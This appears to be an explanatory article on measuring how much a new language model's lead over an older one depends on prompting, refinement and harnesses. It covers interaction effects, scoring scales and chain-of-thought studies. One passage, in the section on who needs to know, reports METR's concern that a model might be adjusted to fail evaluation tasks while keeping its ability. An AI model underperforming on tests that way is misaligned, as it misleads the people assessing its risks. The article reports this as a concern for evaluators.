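# How much of a new AI model's improvement depends on elaborate prompting and iterative refinement

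## What it means for a model's gain to depend on prompting

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as do software agents that write code or search the web. Developers release new models several times a year, usually reporting higher test scores than the previous version's. But a score depends on both the model and how someone uses it. A user can ask one question and take the answer, or can write careful instructions, supply examples, point out mistakes and ask for another attempt.

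Suppose an old model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly when a user simply asks them, and a new model answers 75. An expert then writes the best possible instructions for each model, criticizes its answers and lets it revise them. Both scores will probably rise, but the new model's lead may change. If it falls from 15 to 3, anyone willing to do this extra work could already get most of the upgrade's benefit from the old model. If it grows to 25, much of the improvement didn't show up in the simple test.

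The quality of a model's output can depend heavily on who is prompting it. In *LLMs reward expertise*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) describes a conversation between ChatGPT and the mathematician Terence Tao about a newly discovered counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Tao writes short messages, almost never takes the model's advice about what to do next, and makes several of the leaps in reasoning himself. When a reply looks wrong, he remarks that it is more complicated than he had hoped rather than contradicting it outright. Goedecke gets wordier replies when he discusses mathematics with ChatGPT, and he thinks he could not get as far as Tao even with an unlimited budget, because the technique requires understanding the mathematics. He argues that the human is the limiting factor in many tasks.

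That example compares different people using the same model. It doesn't show what Tao would have got from the previous year's model, and some of the result is Tao's own mathematics. Testing whether a new model's gain depends on prompting requires varying both the model and the prompting to see whether the benefit of one changes with the other, which statisticians call an interaction.

### Prompts, training and two meanings of "base model"

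A prompt is everything a model receives before it produces an answer, including the user's words, any accompanying documents or examples, and the standing instructions that a product's maker places before the conversation. A plain prompt states the task once in ordinary words, such as "Summarise this lease" with the lease attached. An elaborate prompt might add that the reader is a tenant with no legal training, ask for the notice period and deposit terms first, and include a good summary of another lease as an example. In iterative refinement, a person or software gives feedback on the model's answer, the model rewrites it, and the cycle may repeat.

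Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. A prompt affects only the conversation that contains it and leaves the weights unchanged.

People sometimes call the answer to a plain request the "base model output", which is confusing because many researchers use "base model" for a model that has only been through pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous collection of documents to predict how text continues. The result, more clearly called a "pretrained-only model", has not been trained to follow instructions. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, since lists of questions are common in those documents. Later training teaches it to answer. The question about upgrades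 concerns finished models of any kind and what they return when a user simply asks.

When a reasoning model beats an older model on plain requests, part of its lead may come from a prompting technique that its developer has built in through training. Earlier chatbots tended to start on the answer straight away, and users learned to ask for the working first. This technique, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often improved answers to hard problems. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, without being asked, because developers train it to do so, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems whose solutions a program can check. An expert could have prompted the older model to show its working too.

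### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as having set inputs and a criterion of success, and calls each attempt at the task a trial. A grader scores each trial. The grader can be a program that compares the answer with a stored one or runs tests, a second language model that applies written criteria, or a human expert. Anthropic runs several trials of each task because output varies from run to run even when the prompt stays the same.

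How testers count those trials can affect the score as much as the model does. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model gets right at the first attempt. If a model has a 75% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 75%. Over three attempts, the same model scores about 98% if one success is enough and about 42% if all three must succeed. A chart that compared a new model's best-of-three result with an old model's first attempt would credit the new model with the gain from the extra attempts.

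The wording of a task can also distort a score. Anthropic describes a benchmark task that requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, while the grading tests check for the file in one particular place. A model can therefore write a correct script and still fail. Adding a line to the prompt that gives the location would fix this for any model capable of writing the script.

Many current benchmarks test agents, which need software called a harness in addition to the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls and no way to repeat a step. It can produce a request to use a tool, but the harness has to carry out the request. In a coding agent, the harness sends the model a task and descriptions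 of the available tools. If the model replies with a command to run the program's tests, the harness executes the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This continues until the work is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

Some people reserve "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and "harness" for the loop that runs the model. But Hugging Face notes that makers of coding products commonly use "harness" for everything except the model. This wider sense is more convenient for comparing models. The separate term "evaluation harness" refers to the software that runs a benchmark and collects the grades.

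Two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses make different choices, as Hugging Face points out. Putting a better model in the same harness also changes the experience. Anthropic notes that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. A published agent score therefore reflects both, even if it is reported under the model's name alone.

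### Three ways the lead could go

Elicitation is any effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, including prompting, revision, harnesses and fine-tuning. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the word more strictly to mean a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve in actual use. Such bounds are hard to establish, because a tester who fails to raise a score after a week has learned only that a week of their effort was not enough. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between a model's score on a plain request and its score after elicitation, therefore means little unless testers also state how much elicitation they did.

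A new model's lead on plain requests can shrink, hold or grow once both models get the same help.

A new model's gain shrinks under elaborate prompting if the prompting substitutes for a better model, adding less to stronger models than to weaker ones. For example, a user wants a polite email turning down a supplier's offer. The old model writes four paragraphs and invents a reason for the refusal, so the user adds rules against both habits. The new model writes a short, honest email at the first request, so the rules have nothing to correct and may even make the email worse. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, a 2025 paper on how prompts fare across model generations, draws an analogy with human skill: novices benefit from explicit procedures, while experts often do worse when they have to follow step-by-step rules consciously. Whether the same is true of models has to be tested.

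A new model's lead over an old one stays the same if elicitation adds the same amount to every model's score. For example, a shop's customers might ask a chatbot about returns. No model can infer that the shop accepts returns for 45 days without being given that information. Once the shop adds its returns policy to the prompt, the old and new models both start answering those questions correctly, so their scores rise by the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change.

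Elicitation can also add more to stronger models than to weaker ones, which widens the stronger model's lead. Suppose someone planning a new kitchen gets draft schedules from an old model and a new one, and the two drafts may look equally good. The person sends both models the same comment, that the electrician has to come before the plasterer. The new model moves the electrician and then adjusts the painter and the delivery of the cupboards, since both depended on the plastering. The old model moves one line and leaves a schedule that contradicts itself. Tao's way of working would fit this pattern if a weaker model could not improve its argument after being told that it seems too complicated, but a single conversation with a single model cannot settle that.

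Which of these happens probably depends on why each model fails. METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI models can do autonomously, sorts failures by how readily elicitation fixes them. A "spurious" failure has little to do with ability, as when the harness cuts off the end of the instructions or the model submits an answer without checking it, with most of its budget unused. A small change fixes the problem on nearly every task. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also allows for tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on one task hurts on another. For example, a model that checks every step carefully may run out of budget before it finishes.

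If the old model's mistakes are mostly spurious and the new model no longer makes them, elicitation helps the old model more and is a substitute. If the old model lacks the ability, and the new model has it but makes formatting errors or stops too early, elicitation helps only the new model and is a complement. The same pair of models could show one pattern on emails and the other on long programming tasks, so there is no reason to expect one answer for every kind of work.

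METR calls its recommendations informed guesses, and had not confirmed by experiment that the types of failure form natural groups. The boundary between them is also less clear than their names suggest, since METR says a "real" failure may come from the limits of the model or from a harness that would take a lot of labour to improve.

### Who needs to know

A ranking of models based on plain requests is a fair guide for people who make plain requests, but it can overstate or understate a new model's advantage for a specialist with carefully developed prompts. If elicitation is a substitute for model improvement on that specialist's tasks, a cheaper old model may do nearly as well as the new one. If it is a complement, the new model would add more than the ranking suggests.

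Organisations face a related choice when a new model comes out, often after spending months on prompts for the old one. They can keep the old model, move to the new one with the same prompts, or move and rewrite the prompts. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* argues that a good prompt for one model may not be good for its successor, so organisations should label their stored prompts by model and test them on the model they intend to use. Anthropic says that teams with their own tests can find a new model's strengths, adjust their prompts and upgrade within days, while teams without tests face weeks of checking. Anthropic sells models and gains from quick upgrades, but having tests would be just as useful to a team that ran them and decided to keep its old model.

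The plain-request score can be badly misleading for people who assess dangerous capabilities, because they need to estimate what a model could do in skilled hands. METR gives several reasons for measuring a model after some enhancement. Someone who steals a model, or downloads a public one, can fine-tune it. Even if the weights are secure, a widely available model will have many users trying many prompts, and it is hard to limit what they might find. A developer might also have adjusted a model so that it fails the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. METR wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggests having a second team try to improve it.

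Redwood Research describes the test team as a stand-in for the users who cause concern, so part of the problem is comparing the team's labour and skill with those users'. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but they do not outmatch the whole community of open-source developers, whose methods keep improving after the test is over.

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes the same idea in its safety and security chapter, which applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Providers that sign this chapter commit to eliciting the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and to testing it with harnesses and tools like those they expect it to have in use.

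## Measuring the same upgrade with plain and with elaborate prompting

Testing whether a new model's lead depends on prompting requires at least four scores. Both models answer the same questions, once with a plain request and once with elaborate prompting or refinement. Suppose refinement raises the old model's score from 40% to 60% and the new model's from 80% to 90%. The new model's lead would then shrink from 40 points to 30.

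| | Plain request | After refinement | Gain from refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| New model | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| New model's lead | 40 points | 30 points | −10 points |

The −10 in the corner is the interaction. A tester can reach it along the bottom row, by subtracting the lead on plain requests from the lead after refinement, or down the last column, by subtracting the old model's gain from the new model's. The two routes always agree, because they add and subtract the same four numbers:

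interaction = (new refined − new plain) − (old refined − old plain)

= (new refined − old refined) − (new plain − old plain)

Asking whether refinement helps better models less is therefore the same as asking whether an upgrade matters less to people who refine. A negative interaction means that elicitation substitutes for a better model, a positive one means that it complements a better model, and zero means that the new model's lead is the same size with plain and with elaborate prompting.

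Two scores are not enough to separate the new model's contribution from that of refinement. If a company moves from the old model with plain requests to the new model with refinement, its score rises 50 points, but it can credit the model with either 40 or 30 of them, depending on which change it counts first.

The tester also has to define "plain". *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* uses the bare text of the question as its plain condition, and its next level adds a request to reason step by step before stating the answer. A tester who instead told the models to answer immediately, without reasoning first, would probably get lower baseline scores and find a larger gain from prompting.

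### From four scores to two curves

"After refinement" can mean anything from one follow-up message to a month of expert work. A fuller design tests each model at a range of budgets, measured in money, computing or hours of labour, and records its best score at each. The scores form one curve per model, and researchers can then check whether the vertical distance between the curves changes as the budget grows.

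The four-score test can mislead because it measures each model at only two amounts of refinement. Suppose one round of revision raises the old model's score from 40% to 44% and the new model's from 80% to 88%, while ten rounds raise them to 60% and 90%. The new model's lead is then 40 points without revision, 44 after one round and 30 after ten. A tester would call refinement a complement to the upgrade after trying one round, but a substitute for it after trying ten.

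A buyer can also use the horizontal distance between the curves to see how much effort the old model needs to match what the new one does on a plain request. Sometimes no amount of effort is enough. In this example, the old model is still 20 points short after ten rounds.

### Points, ratios, errors and odds

The benefit of refinement can shrink from one model to the next on one scale but not on another. Here are the same four scores on four scales.

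| Scale | Old model (40% to 60%) | New model (80% to 90%) | Benefit for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +20 | +10 | Half as large |
| Ratio of scores | × 1.5 | × 1.125 | Smaller |
| Share of errors removed | 33% (60 errors to 40) | 50% (20 errors to 10) | Larger |
| Odds of success | × 2.25 (0.67 to 1.5) | × 2.25 (4 to 9) | The same |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% success rate means four successes for every failure. The table's arithmetic is correct, but whether refinement is a substitute for the upgrade or a complement to it depends on how the gain is measured. It is a substitute when the gain is measured in percentage points or as a ratio, a complement when measured as the share of errors removed, and neither when measured in odds.

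Percentage points are a suitable measure for anyone who counts finished work. At a support desk that gets 1,000 tickets a day, refining the old model's answers would resolve 200 more of them, and refining the new model's answers would resolve 100 more. If each extra resolved ticket is worth the same, refinement is worth half as much after the upgrade.

When the user pays for every attempt and throws the failures away, the ratio between the refined and plain scores matters. Refinement lowers the cost of a correct answer only if it multiplies the score by more than it multiplies the cost of an attempt. The cost of an attempt could therefore rise by a factor of up to 1.5 for the old model, but only 1.125 for the new one. A single round of revision roughly doubles the number of calls to the model, so on this criterion alone refinement would not be worthwhile for either model.

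The share of errors removed is the better measure when failures are especially harmful, such as when one bad step ruins a long job. If steps fail independently, refinement takes the new model from one failure in every 5 steps to one in every 10, which doubles the average run between failures. The old model goes from one in every 1.7 steps to one in every 2.5, which lengthens the average run by only about half. For long jobs, refinement could reasonably be called more valuable after the upgrade, even though it now corrects fewer answers.

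Odds are mainly useful to researchers who want to know whether the same help moves both models equally far, setting aside how much room each had left to improve. The number of percentage points a model can gain or lose is limited by 0% and 100%, but its odds can keep doubling or halving as its score approaches those limits. Using odds still assumes that doubling them is an equal achievement at every level of skill, which the four scores can't confirm.

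If elaborate prompting raises the old model's score and lowers the new model's, the result shows substitution on all four scales. Such a reversal is therefore much stronger evidence of substitution than a smaller gain from prompting on the new model.

### What a ceiling does to the comparison

A model that scores 80% on a benchmark can gain at most 20 points from refinement, and one that scores 98% can gain at most 2. Once a benchmark becomes easy, refinement will look less useful for newer models, however much it would help them on harder problems. When gains are measured in points, this ceiling effect can make a better model appear to substitute for refinement on any test that stays in use while models improve.

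Switching to odds does not fully solve the problem. A rise from 98% to 99% doubles the odds, but on a 100-question test it is only one more correct answer, which could be luck or a mistake in the answer key. Scores near the floor cause a similar problem. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing, and a technique that needs some initial understanding will appear useless.

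One comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran into both limits. It tested whether a separate planning phase helps agents with tasks that involve reading files. On the harder level, two of the five models already solved every such task without the planning phase, and a weaker model solved few with or without it. The usual remedy is to use harder questions and report results by difficulty band, so that each model has some bands where its score can rise or fall.

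### Choices that can create or hide an interaction

A tester must decide whether to give both models the same prompt or to find the best prompt for each. A shared prompt shows what happens when an organisation swaps the model and changes nothing else. It measures the models' abilities poorly, because its rules usually address the old model's faults. Separate prompts make for a fairer comparison, but only if the tester puts equal work into them. Starace notes that METR, in its research on the length of task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and put less effort into the others.

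Picking the prompt with the best score inflates the result through luck. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and the old model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly with any of them. Its scores will scatter around 60%, and the highest of the 20 will average about 69%. For a new model with a 90% chance, the highest will average about 95%. The tester would report that prompt selection adds nine points to the old model and five to the new one, when it adds nothing to either. Real models vary less than this, since they get many questions right or wrong every time, but the bias is in the same direction. Testers can remove the bias by choosing the prompts on one set of questions and scoring them on another.

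An alternative is to average over many prompts, which shows what a typical user would get, instead of taking the best result, which is closer to what an expert would get. The two can differ greatly on a single question. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) showed that small changes in the prompt and in the scoring could produce very different results from the same model. Replacing "Please" with "I order you" changed accuracy on individual questions by as much as 60 percentage points, but these differences largely cancelled out over the whole set. Testing one wording on a handful of questions therefore gives weak evidence about either model.

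Different prompting techniques can produce similar gains. *ReasonLab* (2026) varied the prompt on multiple-choice questions and held everything else fixed. Five techniques beat a direct question by 3.92 to 4.69 points, with no detectable difference among them, though they ranged from a short role-assigning clause to a procedure that writes three worked examples first. Two others, neither of which asks for reasoning, gave no improvement. A tester who chose one of those two as "elaborate prompting" would have concluded that prompting does nothing.

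Part of a weak model's gain from elaborate prompting can come from fixing the format of its answers. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) catalogued the techniques in 72 harnesses built to raise a weaker model's scores. Nearly all of them included code that reliably extracts the chosen option from the reply, while elaborate methods such as voting among several answers were much rarer. If the weaker model makes more formatting errors, repairing them will look as if the harness had made up for weaker reasoning. Testers can check for this by using the same extraction code, which accepts varied formats, with plain prompting.

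The comparison should also account for cost. Refinement multiplies the number of calls, and each call to the new model may cost more. If each costs five times as much, a fair comparison for a buyer gives the old model five attempts for every one by the new model. Even the same one-line question can use far more computing on the newer model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, an analysis from an organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, and that switching on its extended thinking multiplied the amount by a further 10 to 20.

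Running each question many times reduces the noise, but the score then depends on how many attempts must be correct. When Meincke and colleagues required GPT-4o to answer a question correctly in all 100 attempts, it passed on about 30% of questions, barely above guessing. Under less strict standards, it passed on up to 48%. If the new model is mainly more consistent than the old one, its lead will be larger under the strict standard.

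### Telling an interaction from noise

An interaction is harder to measure than a score because it combines the errors of four scores. If each percentage in the example came from a separate sample of 100 questions, the estimate of −10 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about −27 to +7. The data would be compatible with strong substitution, no interaction or mild complementarity. With 1,000 questions per score, the interval would narrow to about −15 to −5. Testers can reduce the error further by giving all four combinations the same questions, so that differences in difficulty between samples don't add to it.

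Repeated attempts at one question do not count as new questions. A common way to see how much the interaction varies is to draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, keeping all the attempts at each question together. The interaction is then recomputed, and the whole process is repeated thousands of times.

The other standard tool is logistic regression, which predicts success from the model, the prompting and a term for the combination of the two. The tester fits it with and without the combined term and checks whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would. Starace used a version that also allows for the difficulty of each question. Logistic regression works in odds rather than percentage points, and the choice can change the result. With the four scores in the example, the tester would find no interaction using a simple logistic regression, however many questions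 they added, but would eventually find a clear one using a test on percentage points. The tester should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results, based on the practical question they want to answer.

### Stating the gain as a multiple of training compute

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare on any scale. Five points on a school mathematics test and five points on a set of research problems are not the same achievement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The method has four steps:

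1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would have produced the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute. This measure is useful here because it puts prompting and model improvement in the same unit. If a new model represents ten times the compute of the old one and prompting has a gain of 9, prompting the old model recovers nearly all of the upgrade's improvement on that test.

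The estimates come from published results, not new experiments. The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting uses PaLM, a family of Google models. On two sets of mathematical word problems, the prompt improved the version with 62 billion parameters, or weights, by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The larger model took about nine times the compute, so the gain from prompting was equivalent to a roughly ninefold increase in compute.

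The figure of nine times the compute probably overstates the prompt's value, because Google had trained the larger model on too little data for its size, so the extra compute improved it less than it could have. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a newer family of models on eight other tests, seven of the results fell between 1.2 and 2 times the compute. The eighth test gave no usable estimate, because without the prompt the larger model scored worse than the smaller one. The newer tests were also mostly less mathematical, which accounts for some of the drop. A very high figure may mean only that extra training does little for that test.

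Compute-equivalent gain is also a scale with its own definition of "the same benefit", namely the same multiple of training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better software as a sideways shift in the curve that links training compute to capability. If a prompting technique shifts the curve by a factor of five everywhere, its compute-equivalent gain is 5 for every model. Its gain in points will be large where the curve is steep and small where the curve flattens near 100%, so a constant multiple can look like substitution when measured in points.

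The multiple may not be constant across models, though. Davidson and colleagues measured each technique at one model size and declined to extrapolate, noting that chain-of-thought prompting usually helped bigger models more. Research on training methods has since run into the same problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single multiple with a function that changes with the amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates improvements that add the same capability at every training budget from those that may add much more at large ones. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), one analysis accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. These results are about training, not prompting, but they give good reason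 to distrust a multiple measured on last year's model and applied to this year's.

Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis of reasoning models applied the method to a more recent change. It fitted a curve linking pretraining compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely reasoning-trained successor. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models and three benchmarks, the estimated multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value near 10. In the Anthropic models, reasoning training and longer thinking when answering contributed about equally to the improvement.

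Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had to guess which older model each reasoning model grew out of, and it had little data. The factor of ten is best read as a rough estimate of the gain from building step-by-step reasoning into the model. The analysis compared models without varying users' prompting, so it can't show whether that gain depends on how users prompt.

### How far published tests lag behind

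Much of the academic literature does not provide the four scores. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They began with 112,303 records from the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, most of them dated between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model used titles and abstracts to select 18,574 papers, and the researchers checked its coding against a sample they had labelled themselves. They obtained the full text of 4,766 of the selected papers.

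For each paper, the audit compared the most capable model tested with the most capable model available to the public at the time of the test. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. Among the 12,668 papers it could score, the tested model was behind by a median of 10.45 points, compared with 10.85 in the audit's first version. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later the same year.

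The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and most papers don't give a test date. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the papers that give a date, the median is only 3.52. There is a gap under every assumption, but the estimate of "about ten points" is much less certain than one would expect from the number of papers behind it.

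The 10.45-point gap comes entirely from the choice of model, not from prompting. Researchers tested older releases, or the weaker and cheaper versions of current ones. Gringras and Salahshoor call the problem a "publication elicitation gap", but the index gives each model one score, so papers that test the same model get the same result however good their prompts are. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family was already available and had come out within 90 days of the one tested. For these papers, the median distance to the stronger model was 12.63 points. Because they are a selected group, subtracting that figure from the overall median would not show how much of the gap comes from testing older models and how much from testing weaker versions.

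In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor recorded whether papers described their prompting, but did not assess the quality of the prompts. Of the full-text papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21.2% reported whether the reasoning was switched on.

They do give one example of how much weak elicitation might lower a score, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. It starts from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a good harness and applies nine downgrades, including removing tools and using a weaker model, to reach 9.9%. Six of the nine are estimates interpolated from other published results, and some of the rest mix a change of harness with a change of model. The calculation also multiplies the nine losses together, as though each downgrade removed a fixed fraction of the score regardless of the others. This assumes there is no interaction on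 the ratio scale, which is what a two-by-two test would have to establish.

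## Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning

A user can ask for chain-of-thought reasoning by showing the model worked examples or by adding a sentence such as "Let's think step by step". In 2022 that sentence could quadruple a model's score on school mathematics, and researchers found that larger models gained the most from it. On many newer models it changes the score by a few points or not at all, mainly because these models often write out their reasoning unasked. This makes it hard to tell what they would score without that reasoning.

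### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model writes its reply one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, and it does a limited amount of calculation for each token. Writing out steps before the answer lets the model spread the work over many tokens and use the result of one step in the next, whereas starting with the answer forces it to do all the work within that limit.

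Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight solved problems before the one the model had to solve. The ordinary prompt gave only the answer to each solved problem. The chain-of-thought prompt included a short worked solution before each answer, and the model followed the pattern by working through the new problem too.

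Wei and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gain by altering the prompt for two Google models. When the models wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave them extra tokens with no content, they scored about the same as with the ordinary prompt. They also scored about the same when they gave the answer before the reasoning, which should have helped if the examples only made the models recall relevant knowledge. Writing just an equation helped on problems with one or two steps, but did little on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that are harder to turn directly into an equation. The gain therefore seems to depend on what the steps contain and on their coming before the answer.

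Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, helps much more with symbol manipulation, mathematics and logic than with other tasks. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of results with and without it from 110 papers. It added an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. Their own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

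Sprague and colleagues explain this by splitting a problem into planning (such as turning a story into equations) and execution (carrying out the calculation). Written steps mostly improve execution. Models did better still when they wrote only the plan and passed it to a program that solves equations exactly. Common-sense questions involve no long calculation, so written steps help less with them.

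### The claim that larger models gain more

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed that the worked examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" to each question, then asked the model to extract a final answer from what it had written. With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples did better on GSM8K, at 48.7%, but required a person to write them. On a commonsense benchmark, the added sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

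In these early tests, Wei and colleagues found that worked solutions in the prompt helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Most models with fewer than 10 billion did worse with them than with the ordinary prompt, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. One example asks how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion-parameter version first converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8. Kojima and colleagues list the larger version's GSM8K score as 17.9% without worked solutions and 56.9% with them.

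On this evidence, chain-of-thought prompting helped better models more. Anyone who compared a small model with a large one without asking for step-by-step reasoning would have missed much of the large model's advantage.

The 2022 results are also an early sign that the measured benefit of reasoning can depend heavily on how researchers obtain the direct answer. Kojima and colleagues tested two phrases for drawing out the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, reasoning raised the model's score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the other. A score of 12.7% is far below what guessing would give, so the first phrase probably failed to get a usable direct answer.

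### Smaller gains on newer models

Chat models soon began to reason step by step without being asked. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, first posted in 2022, tested models on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. It links a sudden rise in scores to ChatGPT models writing out their steps unprompted. When told to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, those models still solved most of the puzzles, so written steps were not their only advantage over earlier models.

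*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, June 2025), the second Prompting Science Report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, measured how much asking a model to reason step by step still helped. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered each question 25 times under each of three prompts. One told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, one told it to think step by step, and one added nothing to the question.

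Five of the eight models were not reasoning models. Asking them to think step by step, rather than answer directly, raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain among these five was 4.4%, for GPT-4o-mini, and could have been chance. The three reasoning models benefited little or not at all. o3-mini improved by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse by 3.3%. Step-by-step prompts also added about 5 to 15 seconds (35% to 600%) to the non-reasoning models' response times and about 10 to 20 seconds (20% to 80%) to the reasoning models'.

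Step-by-step prompting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less consistent. When Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% with step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o showed no significant change, and the other non-reasoning models declined, with Gemini 1.5 Pro down 17.2%. Reasoning helped with hard questions but sometimes caused errors on easy ones. Someone who needs the same right answer every time could therefore be worse off with the technique.

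In these results, training seems to substitute for the prompt, since asking for step-by-step reasoning adds less to models that developers have trained to reason. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of research on such models, reports that they may ignore instructions to "answer directly", so a demand for a direct answer doesn't necessarily stop them from reasoning. Even the non-reasoning models often wrote a short chain of reasoning when the prompt contained only the question. For an ordinary user of those models, the gain from asking for step-by-step reasoning was probably smaller than 13.5%, because the question alone already produced some of that gain.

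### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much spontaneous reasoning affects comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers. They reviewed 20 published comparisons, of which only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the model could still write out its working, so its score "without reasoning" could include some reasoning.

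Their experiment covered 36 models. Twenty-nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters. Six were larger, and the last was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship from Alibaba, with its built-in reasoning mode off. The models answered questions from GSM8K, the competition mathematics benchmark MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Ariel and colleagues held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to test their findings after they had finished analysing the other three. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They averaged each model's gain over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that varied in wording and layout.

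Each model answered in three conditions. In the first, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the second, the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the third, the forced baseline, the researchers' software left no room for working. It wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, or 64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names.

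Many models kept writing when the prompt asked for the answer alone. On average, 43% of answers to these prompts ran past 16 tokens on each mathematics benchmark, and 32% did on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Some long answers only restated the question. A second language model read a sample and found a reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones.

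The wording of the request changed how often this happened. Models told not to show any working "under any circumstances" still gave long answers a third of the time. When the prompt gave no instruction about working, every GSM8K answer was long. That condition is the closest of these to a plain request, which suggests that an ordinary user with an arithmetic problem gets the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting without knowing the technique.

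The long answers were also more accurate than immediate ones. On MATH-500, 38.0% of the long answers were correct, compared with 17.7% on the same questions when models were forced to answer at once and 46.9% with step-by-step prompting.

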